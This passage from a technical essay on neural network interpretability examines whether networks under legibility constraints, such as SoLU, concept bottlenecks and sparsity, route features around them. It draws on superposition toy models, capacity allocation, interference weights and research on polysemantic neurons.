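Madsen and colleagues kept the unnamed remainder in Steerling-8B because smaller models did much worse without it. SoLU models regained their performance when LayerNorm made small activations usable again. Both results suggest the hypothesis that if a constraint stops a network from representing features that would lower its loss, training will use any unconstrained route that restores them.

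Part of the hypothesis is true almost by definition, since gradient descent lowers the loss. To predict anything, it needs an account of when illegible weights have a lower loss than legible ones. Researchers have worked out such an account for superposition in networks small enough to analyse.

### A toy model of superposition

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compress a list of features $x$ into a shorter list $h = Wx$ and then recover it:

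$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T W x + b).$$

Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction that represents feature $i$, and multiplying $h$ by $W^T$ measures how far $h$ extends in each feature's direction. The loss is the squared error on each feature, weighted by the feature's importance. Each feature is present with probability $p$, and when present, its value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

When five features are always present and the network has only two dimensions, it gives the two most important features a dimension each and does not represent the rest. As features become rarer, it starts to represent the others too, at first by placing pairs of features in opposite directions.

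The simplest case has two equally important features, one dimension and no biases. The network can drop one feature and represent the other perfectly. The dropped feature is always read as zero, so the expected loss is the average of its square, $p/3$. Alternatively, the network can use $W = (1, -1)$, so that $h = x_1 - x_2$. If only one feature is present, ReLU removes the negative reading of the other, and both outputs are exact. If both are present, the larger is read as the difference between them and the smaller as zero, so each error equals the smaller value. The mean square of the smaller of two uniform numbers is 1/6, which makes the expected loss

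$$p^2 \times 2 \times \tfrac{1}{6} = \frac{p^2}{3}.$$

At $p = 0.1$, dropping a feature costs 0.033 and placing the two in opposite directions costs 0.0033.

This result depends on the ReLU and on how common the features are. Without the ReLU, opposite directions produce errors even when only one feature is present. The total error is then larger than if the network dropped a feature, and Elhage and colleagues note that a purely linear network never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions. A network can also point both features in the same direction, so that it reconstructs each as the average of the two. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tom McGrath found this solution when features are common.

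| Arrangement | Expected loss | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop one feature | $p/3$ | 0.033 | 0.267 |
| Opposite directions | $p^2/3$ | 0.0033 | 0.213 |
| Opposite directions, no ReLU | $2p/3$ | 0.067 | 0.533 |
| Same direction | $p/3 - p^2/4$ | 0.031 | 0.107 |

Opposite directions have the lowest loss of the four until $p$ reaches 4/7. Above that, merging the two features gives a lower loss. The advantage of superposition therefore depends on features being rare and on a nonlinearity that can filter out interference.

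The nonlinearity also affects how researchers should test for hidden information, because a linear probe can seriously underestimate what a route carries. Shi and colleagues work through a version in which each feature is either on or off. A ReLU reader recovers nearly all of the variation in both features when they are rare, but the best linear reader recovers only half, however rare they are.

### How a network divides its capacity

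Scherlis and colleagues generalize the choice between dropping, sharing and separating features. They define the capacity of feature $i$ as

$$C_i = \frac{(W_i \cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2},$$

where $W_i$ is the feature's direction. If no other feature overlaps it, the sum contains only the feature's own term and $C_i = 1$. Two features in opposite directions have a capacity of 1/2 each, and three at 120 degrees in a plane have 2/3 each. A feature that the network ignores has a capacity of 0. The capacities in a layer can't add up to more than its number of dimensions, so a feature can gain capacity in a full layer only if others lose it.

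At the optimum, a little more capacity would lower the loss equally for all features that share dimensions, meaning those with capacities between 0 and 1. If it would lower the loss more for one of these features than for another, moving some capacity from the second to the first would lower the total loss. A feature can have a full dimension if even the last bit of its capacity lowers the loss by more than this common rate, and it gets no capacity if even the first bit would lower the loss by less.

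Whether any features share a dimension depends on how the value of capacity changes as a feature gets more of it. With diminishing returns, the first half of a dimension lowers the loss more than the second half, so the loss is lower if several features each get a part. With increasing returns, the loss is lower if one feature gets a full dimension before another gets any, so every capacity is 0 or 1. Rare features have diminishing returns because they usually appear alone, and the network can then read them correctly even from a shared direction. The rest of the dimension only removes errors on the few inputs where features coincide.

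Features that share dimensions overlap, and in a layer with at least as many features as neurons, this makes some neurons polysemantic.

Scherlis and colleagues solved this exactly for a network that must add up the squares of many features, each multiplied by its importance $v_i$, with too few neurons to square each one separately. Features share dimensions if

$$\frac{2t}{k-1} < v_i < t,$$

where $k$ is their kurtosis and $t$ is a cut-off that rises as dimensions become scarcer. Features above this range get a full dimension and those below it get none. For a feature that is 1 or −1 when present and 0 otherwise, the kurtosis is $1/p$. If such features are present a fifth of the time, they share dimensions when their importance is between half the cut-off and the cut-off itself. At one per cent, the range starts at only 2 per cent of the cut-off, so nearly all features that don't get a full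 dimension share one.

In the same solution, the pressure for capacity falls as the layer gets wider. If all features have an importance of 1 and a kurtosis of 10, adding one dimension lowers the loss by about 22 when the layer has a tenth as many dimensions as features, by about 5.4 when it has half as many, and by 2 just before every feature has its own dimension. Dimensions added after that don't lower the loss.

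A constraint that stops features from sharing forces each feature's capacity to 0 or 1, so the network loses features it would have represented partially. According to the hypothesis, this loss pushes the network to evade the constraint. But the calculation assumes independent features, and Scherlis and colleagues deliberately leave out other causes of polysemantic neurons. Elhage and colleagues also warn that it is very unclear which of their results apply to real networks.

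### Interference in a trained language model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for the effects of this compromise in a one-layer transformer trained on English text and code, with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. Multiplying the matrix that writes tokens to the stream by the matrix that reads predictions from it gives the direct effect of every token on the score of every next token. There are 16.8 million of these "virtual weights", but the two matrices contain only 2.1 million numbers, so training can't set each virtual weight separately.

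The largest direct weight from the token "IN" raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. Turner and colleagues see no reason for it to be large if training could have set it directly. It does little damage because other parts of the model usually override it.

To study the whole model, they replaced the MLP layer's neurons with 4,096 transcoder features and wrote out all the virtual weights, including those that act through attention. This turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights. They estimated how much each virtual weight changes the model's predictions. Removing the least effective 70 per cent raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85 per cent raised it by about 0.07.

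These small increases fit the capacity account, because superposition is worthwhile only if most of the interference it causes is harmless. They don't mean that 70 per cent of the original model is redundant, because the remaining 30 per cent of virtual weights still number about 99 million, 34 times the transformer's parameter count. In a random sample, 48 per cent of virtual weights lowered the loss on average, so removing the interference doesn't leave a sparse model that people could read. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better set of features would make such a model possible.

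The study measures the side effects of a narrow stream at only one width. Training the same model with wider streams would show whether connections such as the one from "IN" to "utions" shrink as capacity grows.

### Polysemantic neurons without a shortage of capacity

Jermyn and colleagues trained squared-error networks with twice as many neurons as features, so no two features had to share a neuron. With low learning rates, many neurons were still polysemantic, and most of those fired for most of the features. With the highest learning rate, the loss was the same, but 503 features each had a single neuron that responded to nothing else, five had two such neurons, and the other four had neurons that came close.

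To steer training to the readable solutions, Jermyn and colleagues lowered every neuron's starting bias by about 1. At first no neuron fired, so the task loss had no gradient. A small penalty on the biases slowly moved them back towards zero until some neurons fired and ordinary training could begin. A negative bias also helps a neuron filter out interference between the features packed into the 64-number input.

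Even the most readable networks kept about 64 highly polysemantic neurons, which together made a roughly linear adjustment to the output. On a harder task, where the network had to output absolute values, more monosemantic networks had a lower loss. The negative starting bias wasn't enough on this task and had to be combined with either a high learning rate or a weaker penalty on the biases.

The capacity account doesn't explain the difference between these networks, because their sizes, features and losses were the same. Training reached different minima. A designer can therefore sometimes get more readable neurons without increasing the loss or blocking any route around the constraint.

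Chance can produce the same outcome. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) shows that random starting weights may cause one neuron to represent several features, and that training then strengthens the overlap. A fuller write-up, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains the process for a network similar to the toy model above, trained with a penalty on the total size of its activations.

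Each feature starts with small random weights to all the neurons. Training increases each weight in proportion to its size, while the penalty reduces every weight by the same amount. Large weights therefore grow and small ones shrink to zero, until a single neuron represents the feature. This is usually the neuron that had the largest weight at the start. With $n$ features and $m$ neurons, two features have the same starting favourite with probability $1/m$, so the expected number of collisions is

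$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2m}.$$

With 512 features and 1,024 neurons, the expected number of collisions, where two features share a neuron, is about 128. In roughly half of these, the two weights have opposite signs and the final ReLU can tell the features apart, so nothing pushes them onto separate neurons. Adding neurons reduces such collisions only slowly. A network with $n$ features would need about $n^2/2$ neurons to bring the expected number below one, which is 131,000 neurons for 512 features.

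A commenter objected that the result probably depends on the training data, which never contained two features at once. If features sometimes appeared together, sharing a neuron would cause errors, and training might assign them to separate neurons. The researchers replied that unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, but agreed that the effect of co-occurrence needed testing.

The penalty in this model is a common way to encourage sparse, readable activations. Here it gives each feature a single neuron, as a designer would want, but it also preserves the accidental collisions, which add no capacity to the network. Shi and colleagues say that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in trained models comes from a shortage of capacity rather than other causes.

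### The loss function and correlated data

Networks that do lack capacity don't always share neurons among features. Shi and colleagues describe work by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, who trained a network with 50 neurons to apply ReLU separately to each of 100 rare features. With squared error, the network handled half of the features and dropped the others. When they raised the errors to a higher power, such as the fourth, the network spread the errors almost evenly across the features. Each feature then used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features.

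A simplified calculation shows why the power in the loss matters. Suppose a network has 100 features to represent, and each one it drops has an error of 1. Dropping 50 features gives a loss of 50, whatever the power. If the features share neurons instead, and each has an error of $e$, the loss is $100e^2$ with squared error and $100e^4$ with the fourth power. Sharing gives the lower loss if $e$ is below 0.71 in the first case and below 0.84 in the second. The same shortage of neurons can therefore lead to dropped features under one loss and polysemantic neurons under another.

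Correlations between features also matter. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) trained networks to compress lists of the words that occur together in internet text. It concludes that the usual account, which treats interference as something to minimize and filter out, is incomplete for such data. According to Shi and colleagues, correlated features in these networks can help to reconstruct one another. This may be why, in *Sparse Transformer*, features that often fired together shared neurons after a sparse layer was compressed into a dense one.

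### Closing a route should cost loss

The hypothesis makes three predictions about the constrained networks. Closing a route around the constraint should raise the loss, since the network was using that route to represent something useful. Widening the network should reduce evasion, because a wider network gains less from further capacity. Evasion should stop once every useful feature has its own dimension.

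The first prediction has the most support. Concept models lost accuracy when their designers replaced soft values with hard ones, and dense toy networks had a lower loss than mixture-of-experts networks, which had less superposition. The 30 to 50 per cent penalty in SoLU models without LayerNorm also fits the prediction, although some of it may arise because the models are harder to train.

Ragkousis and Parbhoo's concept models allow a stricter check, because an ordinary network's accuracy shows roughly how much is lost by predicting from the concepts alone. The last column gives the share of this lost accuracy that a jointly trained model recovered by using soft values.

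| Task | Hard concepts | Soft, joint training | Ordinary network | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 46.3% | 98.2% | 100.0% | 97% |
| Birds | 56.1% | 72.3% | 84.4% | 57% |
| Intensive care | 82.7% | 83.7% | 92.7% | 10% |

If training always used an available route to restore missing information, all three shares should be high. In the intensive-care model, a route was available and useful information was missing, but training restored little of it. The concept loss may have penalized leakage too heavily, or gradient descent may not have found a way to encode the information.

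Networks also use routes they don't need. For example, Debot and Marra's digit-adding models with flexible predictors used an unnecessary bypass before a penalty discouraged it. So a rise in loss after closing a route is good evidence that the network depended on it, but the network may have used the route even if loss doesn't rise.

### Added width should reduce evasion

The one-hot calculation is consistent with this prediction, since the advantage of sharing neurons shrinks as the number of neurons grows. Shi and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Kong and others split neurons into several sparser ones while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed. This lowered measures of polysemanticity and improved accuracy, especially when each neuron had many features to represent.

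However, the width has to be added where the network is short of capacity. In *Sparse Transformer*, a wider MLP layer can make up for fewer active neurons, but it also crowds the 256-dimensional stream with more overlapping directions. The squared cosines between one neuron's output vector and all the others add up, on average, to at least 3 for the dense layer of 1,024 neurons and 31 for the sparse layer of 8,192. The extra overlap is much less harmful than these totals suggest, because at most eight neurons are active at a time.

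Width may also make no difference when features greatly outnumber dimensions. Elhage and colleagues found that doubling the dimensions of their toy network doubled the number of features it learned, so the fraction of a dimension per feature stayed the same. A larger language model may likewise use its extra width for features that a smaller one does not represent. This could be why the penalty for SoLU without LayerNorm was greater in larger models. Width matters relative to the number of useful features, and nobody knows that number for real text.

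Adding concepts to a concept model can increase leakage, as it did when Mahinpei and colleagues added random concepts. But leakage falls when the added concept is one the task needs, as in their three-coordinate example.

### Ample capacity should end evasion

This prediction holds best for superposition in toy models. Shi and colleagues report that when Stevinson and others gave a small classifier as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions at right angles to each other. In the one-hot example, sharing neurons has no advantage once there is only one fewer neuron than there are features.

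The pressure for capacity fails to predict evasion in polysemantic neurons, as experiments by Jermyn and colleagues and Lecomte and colleagues show. It also fails for concept models, which leaked information even without joint training, when nothing in training pushed the first stage to help with the task. Supplying all three concepts in the three-coordinate example did not eliminate leakage either.

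These failures have a common explanation. A shortage of capacity can give an illegible solution a lower loss than any legible one. When capacity is ample, the two may have equal losses, and starting weights, learning rates and accidental patterns in the data then determine which one the network learns. Extra capacity removes the pressure towards illegible solutions without creating any pressure towards legible ones. To create that pressure, a designer needs something else, such as Jermyn and colleagues' negative biases or Debot and Marra's penalty.

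### Which route a network takes

The capacity account estimates how much a network would gain from representing more features. That gain is the same whichever way the network gets around the constraint, so the account can't predict which way it will use. At most, it predicts that the network will learn some way around the constraint if the gain outweighs the drawbacks. The compressed ReLU network and the intensive-care model show that even this depends on the loss and on which solutions gradient descent can find.

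Comparing how much each way around the constraint adds to the concept loss would make the prediction more specific. In the example of two bird species without red crests, encoding the species in very negative logits added far less to the concept loss than encoding it in probabilities of 0.02 and 0.10, and the gain on the task was the same. On this account, a model that could use either range of values would be more likely to use the very negative logits, though training would also have to find that encoding.

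Whether a network can evade a constraint may depend on whether the constraint limits activations or weights. Shi and colleagues review a result by Adler and Shavit showing that a layer can store a very large number of rare features in a few dimensions, but computing new features takes more parameters. For certain large families of functions, a network that can be set to compute any member needs a parameter count that grows at least as fast as the number of outputs. A limit on activations doesn't reduce the parameter count, so a network may be able to get around it by rearranging its computation. If the limit is on nonzero weights, the network has fewer parameters to compute with, and rearranging its activations can't make up for the loss. This fits the large amount of compute that weight-sparse transformers need, although inefficient hardware accounts for part of it. The theorem is about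 whole families of functions, so it doesn't set a minimum parameter count for any one trained model.

Even within a single layer, total capacity doesn't fully determine the form of superposition. The ReLU toy networks often arrange features in small groups whose members interfere only with one another, while Scherlis and colleagues' quadratic network puts all the features that share dimensions in one large group. Scherlis and colleagues suggest that designers might control polysemanticity by choosing architectures that produce smaller groups. Prieto and colleagues found that weight decay, which penalizes large weights during training, made arrangements based on correlations between features more common.

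The equal-value condition could apply to routes as well as features. If a network uses two routes at once and both have diminishing returns, a little more capacity in either should lower the loss by the same amount. Narrowing one should then push information into the other. In *Measuring What Matters*, the design that predicts the answer directly from the image had almost no leakage in its concept values, which is consistent with this. But that design was trained only once and differs from the others in several ways. A better test would train concept models that have both soft values and a bypass, narrow the bypass in steps, and measure whether leakage in the soft values rises.
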